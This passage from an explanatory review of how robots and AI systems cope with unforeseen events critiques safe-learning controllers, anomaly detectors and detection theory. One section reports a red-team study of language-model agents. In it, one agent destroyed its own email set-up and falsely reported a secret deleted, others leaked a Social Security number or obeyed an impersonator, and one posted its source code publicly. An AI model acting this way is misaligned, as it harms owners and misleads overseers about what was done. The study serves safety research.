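where φ is a constant that the engineers choose. The A1's settings are κ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and φ = 0.15, which give a floor of 0.77. On this scale, 1 is the edge of the region that the robot must not leave during the rescue. Real-DRL also has a better rule for ending a rescue, since the backup controller keeps control until the robot has returned to the inner region.

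However, the settings printed for the A1 do not meet the theorem's conditions. The backup controller takes over when an error reaches 60 per cent of its safety limit and aims for 18 per cent. Its patch extends 30 percentage points either side of that target, so it ends at 48 per cent, and the controller starts outside the region where the proof applies. Elsewhere the paper gives 30 per cent as the takeover point for the same robot. The controller would then start inside the patch, but the floor would have to be below 0.49, and it is 0.77. The settings for the simulated Go2 fail in the same way as the A1's first set, while those for the cart and pole meet both conditions.

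Two other printed conditions contradict each other for all three machines. For example, when the A1's speed triggers the rescue, the error is 0.36 metres per second. One condition requires one entry in the solver's table to be more than ten times the square of this error, or 1.30, while the other requires the same entry to be less than the square of the patch's half-width, 0.18² or 0.03. The experimenters' program did produce controllers, so its settings or conditions probably differ from the printed ones. These may all be misprints, but the theorem as printed does not cover the robots in the experiments.

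Mao and colleagues add a further protection for cases where the mismatch exceeds κ. The software compares the latest state with the one its model predicted, attributes the difference to mismatch and adds a command to cancel it. This should work well against a steady push. If a push accelerates the robot at 2 metres per second squared, the software can add the same amount of braking. But the correction may achieve nothing on ice. If the robot commands braking at 2 metres per second squared and gets only 0.49, the software would raise the command to about 3.5, and the robot would still get 0.49.

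### What "tolerating unknown unknowns" covers

Cao and colleagues say their system tolerates unknown unknowns. The theorems, once repaired, would support this claim for any event whose effects stay within certain limits, even one that nobody had anticipated. The table applies those limits to some familiar examples.

| Event | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Small, varying jolts | Yes, if the mismatch stays within its limit |
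| Light, steady push | Not in the runtime learning machine; in Real-DRL, if it is small enough |
| Kick that breaks a speed limit between two readings | No, because the harm precedes the rescue |
| Ice | Only if the feet fall just slightly short of the commands |
| Broken leg or faulty height sensor | No, because the proofs assume working parts |
| Sideways slide off a kerb | No, because the A1's safety set has no limit on sideways movement |

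A sudden kick is a problem for any method that responds only after a disturbance has had an effect. The kicked football in the earlier example could push the A1 past Cao and colleagues' speed limit before the backup controller received a single reading. Their proof assumes that the robot is exactly on the edge of the envelope when the backup controller takes over, which is reasonable for a disturbance that builds up gradually but not for a hard blow.

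The kerb illustrates a different limitation, which is that engineers must still list the states that count as harmful, even though they no longer have to list the events that could cause harm. If they have never thought of a type of harm, they will not write a limit for it, and the backup controller will not respond to it, however well the sensors work.

### Tests on a cart and a pole

In the first experiment, Cao and colleagues used the simulated cart and pole described earlier, with its unfamiliar friction and random disturbances. The cart had to stay within 1 metre of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians of upright.

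The experiment compared five methods. Two were learned controllers without a backup, Phy-DRL and CLF-DRL, which uses a similar reward but has no physics formula. Another two paired each of these controllers with a fixed, Simplex-style backup, and the fifth was the runtime learning machine. In the first episode, from two starting positions, only the runtime learning machine stayed inside the safety set. It also learned quickly and steadily in five training runs that differed only in their random numbers.

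The results across seeds are reasonable evidence about learning, but the safety comparison uses only two starting positions. The team also made the Simplex versions itself, by switching off the fresh model and the data correction in the runtime learning machine. The result is therefore better evidence that these two features matter together than that the system would beat another group's best design.

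Cao and colleagues then tested whether the learned controller had learned from its rescues. They switched off the backup and ran the cart from ten random starting positions for 2,000 steps each. After five episodes of learning, the controller kept the cart and pole inside the safety set, and after twenty it kept them inside the smaller envelope. In a separate comparison with ten seeds, correcting the learner's data led to higher and steadier rewards than leaving it uncorrected.

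### Tests on robots and simulated ice

On the real A1, the runtime learning machine kept the robot within its limits in the first 15-second episode, but the two simulator-trained policies did not. Over 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, it also earned higher rewards than the policy that kept learning without a backup. To test the learned controller alone, Cao and colleagues filmed episodes 1 and 20 with the backup controller switched off. They concluded that by the end it could keep the robot safe. This evidence comes from one robot, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Cao and colleagues also report that the robot stayed safe in the staged tests with kicks, pushes and a dropped weight.

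The simulated Go2 had a harder task. Cao and colleagues gave it a policy trained for the A1 on flat ground, although the two robots differ in weight, height and motors. They sent it across the icy terrain at 0.7 metres per second, first forwards and then backwards, with and without the staged kicks and sensor errors. They report that the runtime learning machine was much safer than a fixed backup or no backup, but they present the results only as videos, with no counts of falls or runs.

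In a similar test, Mao and colleagues trained each learning method on the Go2 for 4,500 episodes in a simulated landscape with trees, loose stones and patches of ice. A navigation program planned the robot's movements between four waypoints, and the controllers had to carry them out.

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | Fell | 0 | – | – |
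| Phy-DRL | Collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance (fixed backup) | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex (fixed backup) | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's backup controller alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The backup controller completed the course without any learning. Adding the learned controller cut the time by 18 per cent and energy use by 19 per cent. The table seems to describe one trip per method, so it can't show how often each would fail.

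The safety limits in this test were also loose, allowing the body height to differ from the commanded height by 0.6 metres. If the commanded height was about 0.3 metres, as in Cao and colleagues' test of the same robot, a Go2 lying on the ground would still have been within that limit. Protection against falls must have come mainly from the other limits, on speed and two of the body's angles.

Real-DRL also tries to give the learner more practice with rare, dangerous moments. It stores rescues in a separate replay buffer and draws a share of each training batch from it, equal to

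ρ₁·sᵀPs + ρ₂

up to a maximum of the whole batch. The share should rise as the robot approaches its limits. In the cart-and-pole test, with ρ₁ = 10 and ρ₂ = 0.1, it rises from 10 per cent to the whole batch by the time sᵀPs reaches 0.09. Mao and colleagues trained the system in surroundings that were unusual only 10 per cent of the time, then tested it in the unusual part with the backup off. From five starting states, the controller that had used this scheme was safer than one trained from a single buffer. For the Go2, however, they set ρ₁ to 0.01 and ρ₂ to 0.05, so the share rises only from 5 to 6 per cent. The Go2's results are therefore little evidence for this part of the design.

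### Twenty trips through a forest

Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026) make the most informative comparison in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*. Their system, CogRun, runs entirely on a computer that the robot carries, so it works without a wireless connection. They tested it on a real four-legged robot in a forest, against both of the group's previous systems and model predictive shielding, another method with a backup controller. Each system made 20 consecutive trips along a path of packed dirt and rounded stones, learning as it went.

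| System | Lost balance | Collided | Got stuck in terrain beyond its abilities | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime learning machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

(The paper prints the last figure as 118 out of 20, but the other columns leave 11.)

The two systems presented in their papers as safe in the face of unknown unknowns lost their balance on about a third of the trips. These failures do not refute the papers' theorems, because a forest can easily violate the assumptions. But the promised safety was unreliable there, and short videos of successful runs were a poor guide to how often the systems fail.

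CogRun's advantage is probably not due to chance. If CogRun and Real-DRL were equally prone to falls and collisions, and the trips were independent, all nine failures would happen to Real-DRL in only about 1 in 1,600 experiments. The trips were not fully independent, because each system carried what it learned on one trip into the next. CogRun's twenty trips without a fall or collision are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

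The reason CogRun did better is less clear. Its backup combines a route planner that avoids obstacles with the physics-based controller from Real-DRL. Both systems used the same controller for balance, so the difference between seven falls and none must come from something else. The planner may have chosen easier ground, or CogRun's learned controller may have needed the backup less often.

A gradual handover could have had this effect. CogRun mixes the network's command with an average of the backup's past commands, weighting the past commands by sᵀPs, up to a maximum of 1. If the network commands braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the past commands average 1.5 and the weight is 0.3, the robot brakes at 0.8. Near the edge of the envelope, it relies almost entirely on the past commands. In a simulated off-road vehicle, Cai and colleagues found that adding this feature raised the rewards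 over five seeds of 60 episodes each, but they did not test it separately on the forest robot.

The gradual handover matters because CogRun's full backup acts late. It takes over only when the robot has left the safety set, meaning that the robot is less than 1.2 metres from an obstacle or its body height is outside the range of 0.15 to 0.45 metres. A robot 1.2 metres from a tree still has room to turn, but one whose body has dropped to half its normal height may already be falling.

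CogRun's way of choosing past experiences could be a weakness when something rare happens. It ranks them by how similar they are to the present situation, how often their type has occurred and how recently. Similarity can add at most 1 to the score. The other two factors together add

log(Σ Δ^(−λ))

where each Δ is the time since one occurrence of that type and λ controls how fast memories fade. With λ = 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), a type that occurred ten times about 100 readings ago scores 0 before any credit for similarity. A slip that happened once, 1,000 readings ago, scores −3.5, or −2.5 if it matches the present situation perfectly. The common experience therefore ranks higher even if it is irrelevant. Keeping the backup's experiences in a separate buffer reduces this problem, since ordinary walking cannot crowd them out, but frequent rescues from loose stones could still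 crowd out a single rescue from ice.

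## Finding unknown unknowns before and during operation

A backup controller acts only after an event has disturbed the machine. Engineers would rather find the event beforehand, or at least notice it in its first seconds. But if they can find an event by searching, it may never have been an unknown unknown.

No search for unknown unknowns can succeed under Bartz-Beielstein's definition, but Cao and colleagues' wording allows an unknown unknown to later become a listed hazard.

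Whether a fault counts as an unknown unknown also depends on which searches people normally make. If a week of routine testing would expose the fault, it was not an unknown unknown by the standard of a competent team, even if a careless team missed it. So once a search method becomes routine, the faults it reliably finds no longer count as unknown unknowns.

However, every search needs something to start from, and each method below has that only because at least one of the four conditions (novelty, data, timing and distribution) does not fully hold.

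### Searching for confident errors

Confident errors are the easiest surprises to look for, because the inputs that cause them often already exist. In Beat the Machine, a game by Joshua Attenberg and colleagues, players earned money for finding web pages that a classifier mislabelled, and earned more if the classifier had been confident.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). Their software groups high-confidence inputs that have similar features and confidence. It then selects inputs one at a time for a person to label. It samples a few inputs from every group, then concentrates on the groups that have produced errors.

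Among the delivery robot's 10,000 high-confidence photographs, the classifier calls 500 white dogs cats and makes another 95 errors scattered among the rest. A person who checks 200 photographs at random will find about 12 errors. If the software first sorts the photographs into 20 groups of 500, and the white dogs form one group, the person can check five photographs from each group and find about six errors, five of them in the white-dog group. Checking another 100 photographs from that group will find 100 more errors.

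This advantage disappears if the errors are scattered evenly, or if the features used for sorting do not capture what the white dogs have in common. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm can do better than a blind search without informative features. They tested their method on images and two text tasks, with classifiers ranging from decision trees to neural networks, and found it effective across these settings.

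The method only relaxes the data condition, because the white dogs must still be among the unlabelled photographs. It also needs a person who can recognise a white dog. If a photograph shows an object that nobody has ever seen, that person might be no better than the classifier at identifying it.

Choosing informative features is a form of anticipation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, propose using a tool that could reduce the need for anticipation. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large set learned from data. Researchers have had some disappointing results when using these features to act on concepts they already had in mind, but Peng and colleagues argue that the tool is much better at discovering concepts nobody was looking for. In the robot's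 classifier, for example, one feature might respond to pale fur, though somebody would still have to look through the features and realise that this one matters.

### ISO 21448 and the unknown hazardous area

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 makes this kind of search part of development. The standard, published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle can cause when no part of it is broken. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera that is working as intended. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

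ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the standard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A red light on a clear day | Low sun in the camera |
| Unknown | A new kind of statue beside the road | A pedestrian in a reflective costume, before anyone has thought of it |

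Developers have to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can shrink the known area by redesigning the vehicle or restricting where it drives. To shrink the unknown area, they look for new scenarios through analysis, simulation and test drives, and then deal with what they find.

Despite its name, the unknown area is not something people can measure. If a test programme discovers 20 hazardous scenarios, the unknown area contains 20 fewer, but the car is just as dangerous until engineers change something. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of risk, because one that every car meets monthly matters more than thousands that no car will ever meet. The unknown area can also grow while the car stays the same, as it did when shared electric scooters, almost unheard of in 2016, became common in many cities a few years later.

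To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, developers must estimate how often unlisted hazards occur. They can use the rule of three or the Good–Turing estimate if test drives resemble later use. This approach relaxes the distribution condition, at least for the overall rate of surprises.

Developers can also keep searching for unknown unknowns after a vehicle goes on sale. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews how alarms for unfamiliar inputs could support a safety case throughout a system's life. It also covers the safety of the alarms, which matters because an alarm that misses an unfamiliar input can give people false confidence.

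### Scenes that no fleet has recorded

Test drives reveal only situations a vehicle has encountered, so developers also generate scenes. In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues present a synthetic driving dataset of anomalies and unusual cases. They made it because such cases are scarce in public data, and because perception software built around a fixed list of object classes struggles with objects missing from its training. Newer generators, called *world models*, learn from recordings to predict how a scene will look after each action, so driving software can steer through a simulated street.

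Generation relaxes the data condition by creating the missing records. It works best for unforeseen combinations of familiar things. With 50 objects, 40 places, 20 kinds of weather and 30 ways of moving, a program can produce 1.2 million scenes, most of which nobody has imagined. At a minute per scene, 1,000 computers could run them all in 20 hours. A search like this might well have included a whole fleet at dark traffic lights if someone had thought to vary the number of cars.

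A world model does not need such a list, because it can draw on everything in its training recordings. But a randomly generated street will usually be ordinary, so someone has to steer the model towards strange scenes, and people tend to think of kinds of strangeness they already know. The model may also get the physics wrong where it has the fewest recordings to learn from, which is where developers most need it. If a simulated car brakes normally on a kind of ice that was missing from the recordings, developers may wrongly conclude that the real car would too.

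Developers also need a way to recognise failure. A program can detect a collision, but it may not detect that a car has blocked an ambulance unless someone wrote a rule about ambulances. Finally, generated scenes don't show how often a situation occurs on real roads. If a car fails in 300 of the 1.2 million scenes, developers can investigate those failures but can't estimate how often any of them will happen.

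### Twenty researchers and six software agents

A developer can let people try whatever they like on the system instead of listing scenes. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on six software agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory that lasted between conversations, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions.

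Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. They could use any method they thought of, including impersonation and emotional pressure. Shapira and colleagues consider this approach well suited to finding unknown unknowns, because a single example proves that a weakness exists. They report eleven cases in which something went wrong or an agent behaved in a notable way, and five in which an attack did not work as planned.

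An open-ended test can reveal a problem its designers were not looking for. In one test of confidentiality, a researcher emailed an agent a secret to see whether it would pass the secret on to its owner. The agent mentioned that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so after she pressed it and twice confirmed the request, it wiped its own email set-up instead and reported the secret deleted. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the agent's mail software.

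Another surprise came up during an attempt to trap two agents in an endless conversation. One agent's software processed its own earlier messages as if a second copy of it had written them. The agent began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with this supposed copy, and stopped after about six minutes. In a later attempt, the two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days.

Most of the other failures were less novel. One agent refused a stranger's request for the owner's Social Security number, but sent it when the stranger asked for the whole email containing it. Another accepted a stranger as its owner because the stranger had copied the owner's display name. It had detected the same trick in a channel where it could compare account numbers, but not in a new private channel. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this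 gap.

Security specialists already knew about these kinds of weakness. Shapira and colleagues compared their findings with a public list of the ten main risks of applications built on language models, and found five of the ten among the failures. By the standard of a competent team, those failures were known unknowns. The wiped email account and the imaginary twin were more plausibly unknown unknowns, though the list's entry on giving software too much power covers the first in general terms. Two weeks of work by twenty people is also little effort compared with launching a product, so a developer who skipped such a trial could hardly call its likely findings unforeseeable.

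The method mainly relaxes the timing condition, because people provoke the event instead of waiting for it and can then repeat it to collect data. But the study was not designed to measure how often the agents fail, and its records can't be used for this because the researchers did not write down every unsuccessful attempt. Without that count, an attack that succeeded once could have a success rate of one in two or one in two hundred. Both model developers have since released newer models, so some of these failures may no longer occur, and the search has to be repeated for each new version.

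### When every reading looks normal

Some surprises will get past every search, so engineers also try to detect them as they happen. Many detectors raise an alarm when sensor readings look abnormal. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, argue that this method fails in the cases that matter most. They define "unknown unknowns" as situations absent from development and testing in which the system's dynamics change but the distribution of its data does not.

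In a simplified example, half of a vehicle's steering commands are left and half are right, and its wheels follow. Then somebody swaps two wires during a repair, and the wheels turn the opposite way from each command. The commands and the wheel angles are each still left half the time, so a detector that checks each sensor separately misses the change in the relationship between them.

The worn actuator from the earlier delivery-robot example is a milder case. Each reading stays within its usual range, but the leg now moves less for the same command. Banerjee and Gupta's approach monitors the relationship between command and movement directly.

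According to the site Papernotes's summary of the paper, the method, called SPIE-AD, cuts normal sensor records into short windows and finds an equation for each that describes how the readings change. It builds each equation from a list of candidate terms. For three readings, with products of up to two of them, there are ten candidates: a constant, the three readings, their squares and their pairwise products. The software keeps only a few of these and estimates a coefficient for each. A neural network then adjusts the coefficients, within limits, until the equation closely reproduces the readings in the window.

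For a robot's leg, the result might be

change in speed = 1.0 × command − 0.5 × speed

The pair of coefficients (1.0, −0.5) now stands for normal behaviour. To score a new window, the software multiplies each of its coefficients by the matching normal one and adds the results. A normal window scores 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25. If wear reduces the first coefficient to 0.7, the score falls to 0.95. The software raises an alarm if the score lies outside a range it worked out from a separate set of normal windows, without any examples of faults.

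That range guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not on missed events. If the engineers allow an error of 5 per cent, a new normal window will fall outside the range at most 5 per cent of the time. With one window every ten seconds, that still permits 18 false alarms an hour. The scoring rule, as Papernotes gives it, can also give normal and abnormal legs the same score. A leg with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.1 behaves very differently from a normal one, but it also scores 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.25.

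#### Benchmarks and scores

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks for this kind of event. Six use simulated data for drones (UAVEMA and UAVSimG), an aircraft (F8Stuck and F8Slow) and automated insulin delivery (AIDPhantom and AIDCartridge). The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked tube in a drug-delivery device and one of brain activity during epileptic seizures.

They report that SPIE-AD beat the other methods on all eight. The table shows the scores Papernotes lists for six of them. The *F1 score* combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal readings the detector catches, and 100 is perfect.

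| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| UAVEMA | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| UAVSimG | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| F8Stuck | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| AIDCartridge | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked tube | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The real recordings were much harder than the simulations. A score of 70 could mean that 30 per cent of alarms are false and the detector misses 30 per cent of the abnormal readings.

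The other methods do badly here partly because Banerjee and Gupta did not use two common practices that raise scores. One is choosing the alarm threshold using the test data, which no engineer could do for a future event. The other is *point adjustment*, which credits a detector for a whole abnormal stretch if it flags any reading within it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 readings are abnormal, all in one stretch, and that a detector flags 5 per cent of readings at random. It will catch about 5 of the 100, and its F1 score will be about 7 out of 100. But it has a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one reading in the stretch, and point adjustment then credits it with all 100, which raises its score to about 81. A detector that flags only the last abnormal reading gets the same credit, although its alarm comes too late to prevent anything. Banerjee and Gupta found that with both practices,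 even methods without any training could match or beat established ones. This criticism holds even if one rejects their definition.

#### What "no distribution shift" can mean

The definition is less convincing. SPIE-AD uses only windows of sensor data. If whole windows had exactly the same distribution before and after an event, every score calculated from them would too, and no detector could do better than guessing. SPIE-AD does much better, so the distribution of windows must change. According to Papernotes, the evidence for an unchanged distribution comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which in its standard form compares the values of one quantity and ignores their order. The test would also miss the swapped wires. The finding is therefore that detectors can miss a change in how readings relate to each other. This is useful, but narrower than the claim that these events involve no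 shift.

The definition also fits the four conditions poorly. A sheet of ice that nobody had thought of would not count if it made the camera images or the tilt readings unusual, while the benchmarks include epileptic seizures, which doctors have known about since ancient times. Like the staged kicks, the benchmark events are new only to the software, so the tests relax the novelty condition. SPIE-AD needs no description of a fault, so it might still detect one that is new to everyone. But it does need a compact equation for normal behaviour, which is easier to find for a leg or an insulin pump than for a busy street.

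### Why no detector works everywhere

No amount of engineering will produce a detector that recognises everything unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study the mathematics of this problem in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They consider a program that trains only on normal data and then has to sort a mixture of normal and unfamiliar inputs. They ask when its performance will approach the best possible as the training data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

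A detector trained only on normal data cannot learn the best way to classify every input if normal and unforeseen inputs can overlap without restriction. For example, a robot's body might tilt between −5 and 5 degrees in normal walking, and between 4 and 10 degrees during some unforeseen event. The best classification of a 4.5-degree tilt depends on how common the event is and how often it produces that tilt. Normal data contain no information about either.

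Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even when normal readings and event readings never overlap. For example, suppose 1,000 normal readings of a robot's tilt all fall between −5 and 5 degrees. Normal walking might be able to produce any tilt in that range, or it might produce only certain values, with an event producing tilts in the narrow gaps between them. Both possibilities fit the 1,000 readings, but a new reading in one of the gaps would be normal under the first and a sign of an event under the second. The second possibility sounds absurd only because people know something about tilts that is not in the readings.

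Detection becomes possible with suitable assumptions. For example, Fang and colleagues show that a program can learn to detect unfamiliar images if both their content and their style differ clearly from those of the normal images. They conclude that different situations need different detectors and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all of them.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a more hopeful answer in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between normal and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for a program to learn to detect the unfamiliar ones, but they show that modest further assumptions often are. One is that unfamiliar inputs lie at least a certain distance from normal ones. Another is that the two do not overlap and the probabilities of one kind change smoothly from value to value. In some of these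 cases, nobody can say in advance how much data the program will need.

Under the distance assumption, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. If the distance is half a degree, each reading covers a range of one degree, so ten well-placed readings cover all tilts from −5 to 5 degrees. But the A1's state has ten numbers. If they all varied this widely and independently, covering every combination would take at least 10¹⁰ readings, or more than ten years of walking at thirty readings a second. Real walking uses only a small part of that space, so the true figure is far lower, but the difficulty of covering all normal states is one reason such detectors raise false alarms.

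These assumptions relax the distribution condition by not requiring a probability for the unforeseen event, but they still limit where its readings can lie. Engineers cannot check that limit for an event they have not thought of. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have convenient properties, but they are referring largely to standard tests, whose creators chose the unfamiliar data.

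#### Detectors built on classifiers

A detector can also fail because it discards the information it needs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the common practice of building detectors from trained classifiers. Some of these detectors check whether the classifier is uncertain, and others check whether its internal features for an input are far from those of the training data. Neither is the same as checking whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

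A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because training had not required it to tell them apart. A detector based on the distance between features rated a random dog as less familiar than a random normal picture only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Uncertainty is no better a guide in such cases, because the classifier may assign low confidence to a blurred picture of a cat, even though cats are normal, and high confidence to a dog.

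Li and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the features that best separated normal from unfamiliar images improved one standard detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the features that worked best for one set of images made the detector worse on others. Larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual inputs did not remove the underlying problem.

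Engineers can run several detectors that use different information. A camera-based detector might detect a strange object, and one like SPIE-AD might detect a weak leg. Each additional detector covers another kind of difference but adds false alarms, and someone has to choose which kinds to cover.

### After the first encounter

Once a machine has met something new, it can at least learn from the experience. Zhu and colleagues' learner, which adds unlisted states to its list as it reaches them, is a mathematical version of this. Its guarantee is an upper limit on regret, or lost reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Zhu and colleagues give the limit as

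√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The first two terms also appear in the limit for an established method that has the full list of states from the start. The third term is added by starting with an incomplete list.

Zhu and colleagues describe the result as comparable with the best existing methods, but the third term can still make the upper limit on the loss much larger. It is √(HS/A) times the first term, so it is smaller than the first only if the number of actions exceeds the number of steps multiplied by the number of states. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, it is about 16 times as large as the first, regardless of the number of episodes. The actual loss may be much smaller than the upper limit.

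The proof also requires every state to turn up soon. It assumes that, whatever action the learner takes, it has at least a certain probability of moving from any state to any other in a single step. For a million episodes of 10 steps, and a 5 per cent chance of missing a given state in the first 1,000 episodes, that minimum probability is about 0.0003, because those episodes contain 10,000 steps and 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05. This is the rule of three in reverse. A robot on a dry floor would need at least a 0.03 per cent chance of being on ice at the next step, and the same chance of being at the top of a staircase, even if it stood still.

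The calculation applies to one state at a time, although Zhu and colleagues interpret it as applying to all of them together. With 3,000 equally likely states, a learner would still be unaware of about 100 after those 10,000 steps. It would find them eventually, since each state's chance of appearing stays the same at every step.

The method therefore relaxes the data condition by assuming that every surprise will recur often enough for the learner to study it, and the distribution condition by assuming that the probabilities behind those surprises never change. An event like the San Francisco power cut may never happen again in the same form, so a learner may not get another chance to study it.

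On its first visit to an unlisted state, the learner takes the action with the highest average estimate across the states it has listed. Suppose it has listed three states, with estimates of 5, 3 and 4 for stepping forward and 4, 4 and 1 for stepping back. The averages are 4 and 3, so it steps forward, however dangerous the new state is.

Engineers might make the learner more cautious by giving new states a value below the average, which would probably make the robot safer. But Zhu and colleagues show that multiplying the average by any number below 1 can make the learner underestimate a state's value. Their proof of the limit on regret relies on this never happening, so the limit would no longer be guaranteed.
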